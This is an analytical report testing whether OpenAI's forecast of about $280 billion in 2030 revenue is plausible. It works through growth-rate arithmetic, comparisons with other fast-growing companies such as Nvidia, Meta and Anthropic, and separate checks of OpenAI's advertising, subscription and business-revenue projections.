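OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 85% a year from 2025 to reach $280 billion in 2030, compared with about 72% a year to reach $200 billion. Nearly all of the extra growth would come after 2027, when OpenAI would already be a large company. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla grew much more slowly at that size, though the chipmaker Nvidia grew faster. OpenAI's growth rates are calculated from its reported revenue and forecasts.

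### The average rate over five years

OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. To reach $280 billion in 2030, revenue would have to multiply by 21.4 in five years. The fifth root of 21.4 is about 1.845, which means growth of roughly 85% a year. Using $282 billion gives the same rounded rate. The September 2025 forecast of $200 billion is 15.3 times the 2025 revenue, which by the same calculation means growth of roughly 72% a year.

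Raising the 2030 forecast by 40% looks like a smaller change when quoted as an annual growth rate, because it adds only about 12 percentage points. The yearly multiplier rises from 1.725 to 1.845, an increase of 7%, and an extra 7% in each of five years compounds to 40%.

### Growth before and after 2027

The table splits each path at 2027 and uses $13.1 billion as the starting point for both.

| Period | September 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast |
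|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2026 | 129% | 129% |
| 2026 to 2027 | 100% | 107% |
| 2027 to 2030, average per year | 49% | 66% |
| 2025 to 2030, average per year | 72% | 85% |

In both forecasts, OpenAI's revenue more than doubles in 2026 and roughly doubles again in 2027. In the September forecast, it then grows from $60 billion in 2027 to $200 billion in 2030, or 3.3 times. The cube root of 3.3 is about 1.49, so revenue grows about 49% a year over those three years. In the February forecast, it grows from $62 billion to $282 billion over the same period, or 4.5 times, which is about 66% a year.

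The five-year average doesn't show this because it combines two years whose forecasts OpenAI hardly changed with three whose forecasts it changed a lot. It also understates forecast revenue in the early years. At a constant 85%, OpenAI would take in $24 billion in 2026 and $45 billion in 2027, compared with the $30 billion and $62 billion it forecast. Revenue of $26 billion in 2026 would mean faster growth than the average but would still fall $4 billion short of the forecast.

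Growth wouldn't be a steady 66% after 2027 either. At that rate, revenue would be about $103 billion in 2028 and $170 billion in 2029, or $273 billion together, but OpenAI forecast about $302 billion for those two years. It must have expected growth above 66% at first and slower growth later. For example, revenue could be $115 billion in 2028 and $187 billion in 2029, which would mean growth of 85% in 2028, 63% in 2029 and 51% in 2030. The September forecast had growth of 67%, 45% and 38% in those years.

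In dollars, OpenAI would have to add $220 billion of annual revenue between 2027 and 2030, up from $140 billion in the September forecast. It would have to add an average of $73 billion a year, more than five times its total revenue in 2025.

Small errors in the later growth rates would also change the 2030 forecast a great deal. If OpenAI's revenue reached $62 billion in 2027 and then grew 56% a year instead of 66%, it would be about $235 billion in 2030. At 30% a year, it would be about $136 billion.

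### Two ways to get the wrong rate

A common mistake is to calculate the growth rate from annualized revenue, which was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. Reaching $282 billion from there in five years requires growth of only 67% a year. That is less than the 72% needed to reach the older, lower forecast from booked revenue, so someone who mixed the two starting points could conclude that OpenAI had made its target easier. Growing at 67% a year from the revenue OpenAI actually booked in 2025 would give about $173 billion in 2030, more than $100 billion below the forecast.

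The annualized figure can still be used, but it describes sales at the end of December 2025, while revenue for 2030 centers on the middle of that year. Over those four and a half years, sales would have to grow about 77% a year. This is still below 85% because OpenAI's sales grew so quickly in late 2025.

The other mistake is to miscount the years. Spreading the growth over six calendar years instead of five annual steps gives 67%, the same wrong answer as the first mistake, and making both mistakes gives 54%. A calculation over the four years after 2026 has to start from the $30 billion forecast for 2026, which gives 75%. Starting from 2025 revenue instead gives 115%.

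Battelle's April 2025 article shows how easy it is to miscount the years of growth. In the headline, OpenAI has four years to reach $129 billion, but the growth rate in the text correctly covers the five years of growth from 2024 to 2029. Using four years would have raised the rate from about 103% to about 143%.

### How long other companies took

In both forecasts, OpenAI's annual revenue passes $100 billion in 2028, three years after it was $13.1 billion. The research group Epoch AI found seven American companies in the past half century that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue in ten years or less. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten.

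The companies' own reported revenue shows a similar pattern. The growth rates are calculations, and OpenAI's 2028 revenue in the February forecast is an estimate.

| Company | Starting revenue, $ billion | Later revenue, $ billion | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.7 (year to January 2019) | 130.5 (year to January 2025) | 6 | 49% |
| Meta | 12.5 (2014) | 117.9 (2021) | 7 | 38% |
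| Tesla | 11.8 (2017) | 97.7 (2024) | 7 | 35% |
| Amazon | 10.7 (2006) | 107.0 (2015) | 9 | 29% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 10.6 (2006) | 110.9 (2017) | 11 | 24% |
| OpenAI, September 2025 forecast | 13.1 (2025) | 100 (2028) | 3 | 97% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 forecast | 13.1 (2025) | about 115 (2028) | 3 | about 106% |

Epoch's counts differ by a year or so for some companies, perhaps because it adjusted for inflation. That would explain why it includes Tesla, whose reported 2024 revenue was just short of $100 billion. On either count, OpenAI was planning to reach $100 billion in half the time the fastest company took.

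Meta and Alphabet, which earned their money by showing ads to people who used their products for free, are good comparisons for OpenAI's consumer business but worse ones for model access and workplace subscriptions. Tesla had to build factories before it could sell more cars, much as OpenAI has to find computing capacity before it can serve more users.

Amazon is the weakest match because a retailer's revenue includes the price of the goods it ships, but it is still a useful example of how growth slows. Amazon had $88 billion of revenue in 2014 and was growing 19.5% a year, according to Fortune (2015). OpenAI would have to grow about three times as fast at a similar size.

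The table includes only companies that succeeded, so it makes OpenAI's forecast look more achievable than a fair sample would. Many companies that reach $10 billion quickly never get near $100 billion. The Decoder's examples are the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, neither of which had passed $40 billion.

Epoch's search also left out foreign companies. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in six years, from 2017 to 2023. OpenAI reached $1 billion in 2023 and, under its own forecasts, would reach $100 billion five years later. ByteDance comes much closer to OpenAI's planned pace than Meta or Google does, and it too built a huge audience of free users and sold advertising.

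Nvidia is the best precedent if the comparison starts a little later. Its revenue grew 4.8-fold in two years, from $27.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025. OpenAI forecasts 4.7-fold growth from 2025 to 2027, starting from half Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2024 was $60.9 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI expects in 2027. It then grew about 88% a year for two years to reach $215 billion, the figure that the investor Tunguz uses. OpenAI would need to grow 66% a year for three years after 2027 to meet its 2030 forecast.

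So a company of that size can grow that fast. But Nvidia sold equipment to a small number of very rich customers, any of which could spend billions more in a single budget. It also had little competition. The Information wrote in mid-2025 that Nvidia had "a near monopoly on profits from AI." OpenAI has to persuade millions of people and businesses to pay, and it has strong rivals. Nvidia is also a less independent precedent than it appears, because its sales depended on AI companies buying computing power in the expectation of future revenue. If forecasts like OpenAI's turn out to be wrong, some of that demand was based on mistaken expectations.

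### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is the closest recent case. It sells similar products to many of the same customers, and its prospectus gives revenue by quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. The research firm Sacra, also using the filing, put revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

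If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, or 11 times the 2025 figure. In February, OpenAI forecast a less than fivefold rise over two years. Anthropic's gross accounting has little effect on its growth rate unless the share of its sales going through partners changed a lot.

Journalists have reported larger figures for Anthropic, but these are annualized. Sacra estimated $80 billion at the end of October, and 金融界, citing The New York Times, reported that Anthropic expected to pass $100 billion during 2026.

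The filing also matches an earlier leak. In August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported the leaked figure in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, and Anthropic filed a figure of $11.6 billion ten weeks later. So press reports of a private AI company's past revenue can be accurate, but this doesn't make leaked forecasts more likely to come true.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed sharply over the summer, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan notes that lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between those two quarters. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year. OpenAI has to average 85% a year for five years, which is about 17% a quarter. If Anthropic's quarterly growth fell by the same proportion once more, it would be about 15%, below the average OpenAI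 needs.

Anthropic also won some of its business from OpenAI, so its growth overstates how quickly customers' total spending on AI rose. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, avoids this problem by adding the two companies' annualized revenues. The combined figure tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The sum mixes gross and net accounting, but the increase is far too large to be explained by that.

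You and Bye suggest two explanations for the 2026 acceleration. AI coding agents may have become good enough in late 2025 to set off a single burst of sales, as ChatGPT did when it launched. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after that launch, then tripled in 2024. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open up new kinds of work and start another round of growth. OpenAI's 2030 forecast is much easier to believe under the second explanation, because the forecast depends on fast growth continuing well after today's coding products have found most of their customers.

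OpenAI's forecast already allows for a slowdown. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 a year between the end of 2023 and August 2025. At that pace, its 2025 revenue would have grown to about $42 billion in 2026 and $134 billion in 2027, more than twice the February forecast for 2027. A maturing AI company might go from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% growth, then to the 20–30% typical of large technology companies, according to You and Bye. The February forecast follows the first part of that pattern but does not reach the last stage.

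### HSBC's model and other outside forecasts

In November 2025, the investment bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would have revenue of more than $213 billion in 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*). Reaching that would take growth of about 75% a year. HSBC's figure is slightly above OpenAI's September forecast but about 24% below the February one.

HSBC's revenue forecast for OpenAI was below $280 billion, even though its assumptions were fairly optimistic. It expected OpenAI's consumer products to reach 44% of the world's adults by 2030, up from 10% in 2025. It also assumed that a larger share of users would pay and that AI companies would take some of the digital advertising market.

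HSBC's model is better known for its estimate that OpenAI would still be losing money in 2030 and would be $207 billion short of the funds it needed by then. The $207 billion is the gap left after OpenAI's revenue and existing finance, although Lichtenberg at one point describes it as computing power. HSBC estimated that raising the share of users who pay from 10% to 20% could add $194 billion of revenue, presumably over several years, since that is nearly as much as its entire forecast for 2030. The extra revenue would almost fill the gap, before the cost of serving those customers.

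The shortfall HSBC projected depends heavily on costs that OpenAI has since revised. HSBC assumed $792 billion of spending on cloud and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. If the two figures cover the same things, the $192 billion difference would remove most of the shortfall. But HSBC might also have estimated lower revenue if it had assumed less computing capacity.

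Other outsiders were much too pessimistic. In May 2025 FutureSearch forecast that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be $39 billion in mid-2027. You and Bye put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in August 2026, about a year earlier. In Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*, FutureSearch had also called OpenAI's early 2025 forecast for 2029 "plausible in theory but highly implausible in practice." FutureSearch could still be right about 2029, but its error about 2027 gives readers less reason to rely on its judgment.

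### The skeptics and the best replies to them

OpenAI was forecasting revenue growth of more than 100% a year from 2024 to 2029. Battelle objected that no technology company had ever grown so fast for so long. Google grew more than 70% a year in the five years from 2003, Facebook nearly 50% a year from the year before it went public, and Apple 39% a year from 2003 to 2008.

That forecast has since become less extreme because OpenAI grew about 250% in 2025. It would now have to grow about 77% a year to reach Battelle's $129 billion in 2029. Nvidia and Anthropic have also shown that AI companies can grow faster than Google did in its early years, even from a larger base. But the objection still applies to the February forecast, which would require OpenAI to grow faster than Google did from almost nine times Google's starting revenue of about $1.5 billion. Battelle was also right that OpenAI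 could meet its forecast only by selling advertising, which it began testing less than a year later.

Zitron argues that journalists print AI companies' forecasts without asking where the money will come from. A reader's comment on Marcus's newsletter quotes Zitron calling such numbers "fantastical" after Anthropic told investors to expect $18 billion of revenue in 2026. Anthropic took in nearly twice that amount in nine months. It had also beaten its projections for 2025, when its "optimistic case" was $4 billion. In the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, Zitron later criticized a Reuters report that Wall Street was valuing Anthropic on revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion two years ahead.

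Anthropic's results are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast simply because the growth looks absurd. They don't settle Zitron's question about money, because a company can exceed its sales forecast and still spend more than investors will provide.

Peers's objection in The Information to forecasts for 2030, and Chanos's remark about "just guesses," are harder to answer because they concern how far ahead OpenAI is forecasting rather than how much revenue it predicts. Still, OpenAI can hardly avoid forecasting that far ahead. It signs contracts for computing capacity years before using it, and investors asked to pay for that capacity will want to know what revenue OpenAI expects in return. If OpenAI stopped giving them a figure, they would have to make their own estimate. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to produce a forecast for 2030, but that doesn't make the forecast more reliable.

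OpenAI can hardly avoid forecasting its revenue as far ahead as 2030. It signs contracts for computing capacity years before using it, and investors asked to pay for that capacity will want to know what revenue OpenAI expects in return. Without a figure from OpenAI, they would have to make their own estimates. These are good reasons to produce a forecast, but they don't show that it is accurate.

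In mid-2025, two of Peers's colleagues at The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing so quickly that readers had to take their projections "for the next couple of years seriously." Their advice has held up well, but it applies only until about 2027, when the September and February forecasts begin to diverge.

Altman told doubters that they should be able to bet against OpenAI's shares and get burned, Fortune (2025) reported. He also conceded that revenue could fall short of the forecasts if OpenAI failed to get enough computing capacity.

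OpenAI's changing forecasts for 2029 give Chanos some support. In 2024 it predicted $100 billion, according to sources who spoke to The New York Times. It raised this to $125 billion in early 2025 and $145 billion that September, and the February 2026 forecast implies roughly $180 billion to $190 billion. An estimate that rises by 80% or more in less than two years was never very precise. But the changes were all upward and came while OpenAI's sales were growing quickly, so the earlier forecasts may have been too low.

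## Testing the consumer forecast: subscriptions and advertising

Advertising would supply about two-thirds of the $150 billion that OpenAI expected from consumers in 2030. The evidence from 2026 makes the number of users and subscribers it assumed plausible. The advertising forecast is much harder to meet because OpenAI would have to earn roughly 15 to 22 times as much per user from advertising as it did in late 2026.

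### What makes up the $150 billion

The advertising forecast became public in April 2026, about seven weeks after the $280 billion figure. The yearly figures below were reported by Mills at Axios and come from a source familiar with OpenAI's recent presentations to investors. Peers, in The Information, reported slightly different figures, with $2.4 billion for 2026 and a higher $102 billion for 2030. The $102 billion is 36% of OpenAI's total forecast revenue for 2030, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026).

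The table compares this forecast with the closest line in the September 2025 forecast, in billions of dollars. The totals and growth rates are calculated.

| Year | New products and free users, September 2025 forecast | Advertising, spring 2026 forecast | Growth in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 2.5 | – |
| 2027 | 10 | 11 | 340% |
| 2028 | 20 | 25 | 127% |
| 2029 | 35 | 53 | 112% |
| 2030 | 60 | 100 to 102 | about 90% |
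| Five-year total | 127 | about 192 | |

According to The Decoder, OpenAI expected in September 2025 that about $110 billion of the $127 billion would come from free users, through shopping commissions or possibly advertising. By spring 2026 it expected about $192 billion from advertising alone. The $82 billion difference is more than half of the $141 billion that OpenAI added to its five-year revenue forecast in February. Expected revenue from free users may have risen by even more, since the $192 billion excludes commissions.

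If all the advertising revenue belongs to the consumer business, only about $48 billion of that business's $150 billion is left for subscriptions, commissions and other consumer sales. This is an inference from two separately reported figures, but Salis wrote that the consumer line included advertising, and the sizes of the other lines support this. Apart from business subscriptions and the API, the only other line is hardware and new products, at about $15 billion. Even if that line were all advertising, the consumer business would still have to include $87 billion of advertising, leaving at most $63 billion for its other sales.

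### Subscribers and prices

Reuters, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI was planning for 2.6 billion weekly users in 2030, of whom 8.5%, or about 220 million, would pay for a subscription (Cyprus Mail, 2025). In July 2025 about 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, paid for ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month or ChatGPT Pro at $200.

OpenAI later raised its user target to 2.75 billion. If 8.5% of them pay, it will have about 234 million subscribers, and each would need to pay about $17 a month to bring in $48 billion a year. The whole consumer forecast can then be written as one sum:

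2.75 billion users × 8.5% paying × $205 a year + 2.75 billion users × $37 of advertising a year ≈ $48 billion + $102 billion

An average of $17 a month is below the price of Plus but more than twice the $8 price of ChatGPT Go. OpenAI could reach it with, for example, half of its subscribers on Go, 48% on Plus and 2% on Pro. The next table shows the subscription revenue, in billions of dollars, that 2.75 billion weekly users would produce at different prices and shares of paying users.

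| Share of users who pay | All on Go ($8) | Average of $17 | All on Plus ($20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in July 2025 | 13 | 28 | 33 |
| 8.5%, OpenAI's assumption | 22 | 48 | 56 |
| 10% | 26 | 56 | 66 |

OpenAI therefore needs a larger share of its users to pay, without too many of them choosing the cheapest plan. These aims conflict because a cheap plan attracts new subscribers but also tempts existing ones to downgrade. A subscriber who moves from Plus to Go pays $144 a year less. OpenAI can recover some of this by showing ads to Go users, as it does to free ones, but the average advertising revenue in its 2030 forecast is only about $37 per user. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI has promised always to offer a plan without ads but has not ruled out putting them on other paid plans.

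For consumer revenue, these figures are further evidence against Ghaffary's explanation in Fortune that subscription momentum raised the forecast. At the Plus price, the 220 million subscribers that OpenAI was already planning for in November 2025 would bring in $53 billion a year, more than the $48 billion implied by the later forecasts. OpenAI may have assumed a lower average price in November and raised its subscription forecast somewhat since then, but the increase would be small compared with the one in advertising. Subscription momentum could still explain part of the higher forecast for businesses.

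### The missed user target and growth since

OpenAI had about 700 million weekly users in September 2025 and 910 million in February 2026, short of the one billion it had wanted by the end of 2025. The Decoder relayed an explanation that GPT-5 had slowed growth and its "warmer" successors, GPT-5.1 and 5.2, had revived it. The Wall Street Journal reported the missed target in April, along with doubts about OpenAI's revenue and its ability to pay for computing. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*).

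The delay lasted only months. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by 31 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include people who don't use ChatGPT.

Growth from 910 million to 1.2 billion users in seven months is about 4% a month, well below the 10% that Altman had described. But OpenAI can meet its 2030 target with even slower growth. To reach 2.75 billion users by the end of 2030, it needs to grow 22% a year, or about 25% a year to get there by the middle of 2030. Its user numbers grew by roughly 70% in the year to September 2026.

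Growth will probably become harder as fewer people are left to sign up. cafetechinenglish points out in *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets* that an audience of 2.75 billion would be about the size of Facebook's or Instagram's. Still, most of the $150 billion depends on revenue per user. If OpenAI reached only 2 billion users but met its other assumptions, consumer revenue would be about $109 billion.

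### Advertising revenue per user

The forecast of $102 billion from 2.75 billion weekly users works out to about $37 per user a year. In early 2025, OpenAI expected $15 per free user and two billion weekly users in 2030, or about $30 billion. Since then, the expected number of users has grown by 38%, and expected revenue per user has risen to about two and a half times the earlier figure.

Reports of the spring 2026 forecast give different figures for advertising revenue per user, of $3.50 in 2026, $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030. The 2030 figure can't be an average across all weekly users, because $60 from each of 2.75 billion people would be $165 billion, which is more than OpenAI's advertising forecast for that year. Dividing the advertising forecasts by the per-user figures gives about 690 million people in 2026, 920 million in 2027 and 1.7 billion in 2030. OpenAI may be counting daily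 users, or only the people it can show ads to.

Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?* treats the $60 per user as a worldwide average and puts its growth from 2026 at 151% a year. That is the growth rate for total advertising revenue rising from $2.5 billion to $100 billion. Revenue per user would grow about 103% a year to rise from $3.50 to $60.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the usual comparison. Its revenue per user was $57.03 in 2025, according to Mobile Dev Memo. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta had advertising revenue of $63.06 billion and 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $17 per daily user for the quarter, or $69 a year at that rate.

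OpenAI's $37 is a little over half of Meta's $69, but this comparison makes OpenAI's forecast look easier to reach than it is. Meta's figure is per daily user, and a service always has more weekly users than daily ones, so Meta's revenue per weekly user must be lower than $69. If OpenAI's $60 is also per daily user, OpenAI would have to earn 87% as much from each daily user in 2030 as Meta did in late 2026, after only about five years of selling ads.

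However, Meta's advertising revenue per daily user was about 22% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so a free user can be worth more than $60.

### Why country, time spent and buying intent matter

Advertisers pay far more to reach people in rich countries. About 15% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States in April 2026, according to Mobile Dev Memo. It assumes that in 2030 the United States and Canada together will have 10% of users, Europe 20%, the Asia-Pacific region 42% and the rest of the world 28%. OpenAI would then have 275 million users in the United States and Canada. If, hypothetically, they generated half of the $102 billion, each would bring in about $185 a year, and each user elsewhere about $21. New users may therefore bring in less revenue than existing ones.

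The time people spend in ChatGPT limits how many ads they can see. In April OpenAI was reportedly charging advertisers $60 per thousand ads shown. At that price, earning $37 a year from each user means showing them about 12 ads a week. Mobile Dev Memo doubts that the price could survive a large increase in the number of ads. At $10 per thousand, OpenAI would have to show each user about 70 a week. That might be easy on Instagram, where people scroll for long stretches, but someone who asks ChatGPT two questions and leaves gives OpenAI few opportunities to show ads.

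Buying intent could make up for this. Meta has to infer what people might want from their behavior, whereas ChatGPT users often say it outright. A person who asks which running shoes suit flat feet is close to a purchase, and a shoe seller should pay more to reach them than to reach someone looking at a friend's holiday photos. But many people use ChatGPT for schoolwork, programming or personal advice, and those conversations are worth much less to advertisers. OpenAI's revenue per user will depend heavily on how often people ask about things they might buy.

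### Results from the first year of ads

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026. Annualized ad revenue reached $100 million in under two months and $1 billion by the end of August. It was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, EconoTimes reported.

This is very fast growth, but OpenAI will still miss its full-year forecast of $2.5 billion for 2026. It must have earned less than $550 million by the end of August, because it had spent under 200 days at an annualized pace below $1 billion. Even an annualized pace of $3 billion for all of the last four months would add only $1 billion. Assuming steady growth between the reported figures, the year's total would be about $700 million to $800 million, or roughly a third of the forecast. That is also well below the "low billions" that the Financial Times expected in January based on a source, according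 to Fortune (2026).

EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliot predicted the miss in the firm's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026), saying OpenAI would fall short "by a country mile". OpenAI's annualized ad revenue at year-end may still be close to $2.5 billion, so it seems to have reached the planned scale several months late.

The forecast for 2027 is also demanding. If advertising revenue starts the year at an annualized $2 billion to $3 billion, it would have to grow 20% to 26% every month to total $11 billion for 2027. It grew at about that rate between the end of August and late November, but would have to keep doing so for another year. Annualized revenue would then reach around $30 billion by December 2027, above the $25 billion forecast for all of 2028. OpenAI could therefore miss the 2027 forecast and still meet the one for 2028.

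Advertising still earns OpenAI very little per user. Annualized advertising revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion across 1.2 billion weekly users is about $1.70 to $2.50 per user a year, compared with the $37 needed in 2030. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Advertising was only 4% to 6% of that total.

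### The case that advertising will scale

OpenAI has increased its advertising revenue much faster than its number of users. By the end of August it was selling ads in more than 40 countries and opening its self-service system to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. The system let small and medium-sized businesses buy ads without a salesperson, and OpenAI said these businesses already supplied a material share of its advertising revenue.

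OpenAI has also begun to change how it charges for ads, which matters more for revenue per user. Charging each time an ad appears suits companies that want to reach many people. Meta and Google earn most of their money by finding the people most likely to click or buy, and advertisers will pay much more for that. In April, Mobile Dev Memo called the $100 billion goal achievable, but said it would become skeptical if OpenAI did not add this kind of targeting and much better measurement within six to twelve months.

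OpenAI made substantial progress on both in less than five. By the end of August, advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns paid by the click or used bids tuned to results such as purchases. They could also track what people did on their websites after seeing an ad. OpenAI reported that one online shop had earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT ads over 28 days, though OpenAI presumably chose a flattering example.

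### The case that it will not

No advertising business has grown the way OpenAI's forecast requires. Google grew a little over 70% a year in the five years from 2003. OpenAI planned to start from $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and grow 151% a year for four years. Because it will start from less than $1 billion, it now needs to grow more than 200% a year. Meeting the forecast would make it the world's fourth-largest seller of advertising, behind Google, Meta and Amazon. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, considers OpenAI's advertising business different from Google's in its early rise, though he thinks Altman hopes to repeat that rise.

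Advertisers may also lose interest after trying ads on ChatGPT. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about the ads' performance several days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion pace. Agencies spend experimental budgets on new platforms partly to learn about them, so first-year sales can overstate lasting demand. However, the complaints are anecdotal, and revenue doubled over the next three months.

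Showing more ads could drive users away. People value a chatbot partly because it seems to work for them, and they may trust its recommendations less when a seller's ad appears beside them. OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that its measures of trust have stayed strong, but its announcement gave no figures. Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl commercial to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, so people who dislike ads on ChatGPT can easily switch. This would reduce ChatGPT's user numbers and revenue.

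Outside forecasts are far lower than OpenAI's. EMARKETER expects advertisers to spend $5.41 billion on all chatbots in the United States in 2030. That looks too low, because ChatGPT's ad revenue alone had already reached an annualized $2 billion before the holidays, and much of it probably came from the United States, where OpenAI first sold ads.

Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, thought ChatGPT could earn as much as $25 billion a year from advertising by 2030 if OpenAI carried out its plans well, according to Communicate Online's *OpenAI’s Planned Ad Push Could Generate $25 Billion Annually by 2030*. The advertising business would then be less than five years old and earning about ten times its late 2026 pace. But if advertising brought in $25 billion and everything else in the February 2026 forecast went to plan, OpenAI's 2030 revenue would be about $205 billion,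 almost the same as it had forecast in September 2025.

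## Testing the business forecast: company subscriptions and model access

OpenAI expected businesses and developers to pay it about $118 billion in 2030, nearly 30 times what they paid in 2025. Business revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and was then well ahead of the pace needed to reach that total. That makes the business forecast easier to believe than the advertising one. But OpenAI's total sales pace stopped rising in October and November, and competition and its own price cuts could hold back revenue from model use.

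### Paying per employee and paying per use

A company that buys ChatGPT for its staff usually pays a fixed price for each employee's account, known as a seat. OpenAI earns more from seats by selling more of them or raising the price. If an employee asks fifty questions a day instead of five, the employer's bill stays the same, but OpenAI spends more to answer them.

API customers pay for each token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes, so their spending can grow even if OpenAI adds no new customers. An insurer might start by having a model summarize claims, then have it check each claim against the policy and draft the reply, and end up paying several times as much. Agents also increase spending because they work through a task in many steps, all of which use tokens.

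OpenAI found that median usage in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Its researchers are unusually keen users and presumably don't worry about the cost, so paying customers are unlikely to match them.

Price cuts affect seats and API use differently. If OpenAI halves its API prices, existing customers would have to use twice as much to keep revenue the same. They may well do so, because jobs that were too expensive before become worthwhile. If OpenAI halves the price of a seat, existing customers have little reason to buy more, since each employee needs only one. OpenAI would have to sell seats for twice as many employees to make up the loss.

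OpenAI sells its coding tool, Codex, both by subscription and by usage. Panto, a software vendor that collects OpenAI's figures on its blog, lists Codex plans from free to $100 a month or more. Companies can also take Codex-only seats with no monthly fee and pay for the tokens their staff use. OpenAI earns nothing from such a seat while it is idle, but could earn thousands of dollars a year if an engineer uses it to run agents all day.

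### How fast each line would have to grow

In the February 2026 forecast, annual revenue from ChatGPT for businesses grows from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030, according to The Decoder. To grow 35-fold in five years, it would have to slightly more than double every year. API revenue grows from about $2 billion to $47.5 billion over the same period, an increase of about 24-fold that requires growth of about 88% a year.

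Salis's version of the forecast requires revenue to grow 108% a year from business subscriptions and 82% a year from the API. Under either version, combined revenue from the two grows about 97% a year, faster than the 85% that OpenAI needs overall.

If prices keep falling, API usage would have to grow much faster than API revenue. The table shows how much usage would have to grow from 2025 to 2030 to produce $47.5 billion in 2030 under hypothetical price changes.

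| Price change each year | 2030 price compared with 2025 | Usage needed in 2030 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24 times |
| Down 20% | 33% | 72 times |
| Down 50% | 3% | 760 times |

### Why OpenAI cut the API forecast and then raised it

OpenAI cut its forecasts for the API and for agents in September 2025, then raised the API forecast in February 2026. No source gives OpenAI's reasons, but there are some clues.

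EMARKETER saw the September cuts as a possible sign that the API and agents were falling short of expectations. It also cited a suggestion by The Information that OpenAI could build agents into ChatGPT instead of selling them separately, which would move some agent revenue to another line.

The Decoder reports that demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded expectations in 2025, and that OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. The article mentions this to explain OpenAI's poor profit margins, but the unexpected demand would also have given OpenAI reason to raise its forecast. Coding agents may have contributed too. You and Bye suggest that these became good enough in late 2025 to cause a burst of sales, which would place the change between the two forecasts.

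The popularity of coding agents doesn't necessarily increase API revenue, though. EMARKETER listed Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, among businesses that depend on other companies' models, and warned that OpenAI could compete with them. When a programmer using OpenAI's models through Cursor switches to Codex, OpenAI loses API revenue and may gain a subscription. This is another reason to trust the combined $118 billion more than the split.

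### How many seats $70 billion would take

Suppose a business seat costs $300 a year, or $25 a month, which is close to what OpenAI has been earning per seat. OpenAI had more than seven million workplace seats in November 2025, according to Panto, and dividing that year's $2 billion by seven million gives $286 a seat. The full-year figure was probably higher, because many of those seats were new and had not yet brought in a full year's revenue.

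OpenAI would need 233 million paid seats at $300 each to earn $70 billion. Usage charges would reduce that number considerably. The last column compares the seats needed with the more than nine million paying business users that, according to Panto, OpenAI has since reported.

| Usage charges per seat, per year | Total per seat | Seats needed | Compared with nine million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | 233 million | 26 times |
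| $300 | $600 | 117 million | 13 times |
| $1,200 | $1,500 | 47 million | 5 times |

If OpenAI added no seats, each of the existing nine million would have to bring in about $7,800 a year. That is far more than most office workers' chatbot accounts are worth to an employer, but less than a third of the $24,000 a year ($2,000 a month) that OpenAI once planned to charge for its cheapest high-end agents.

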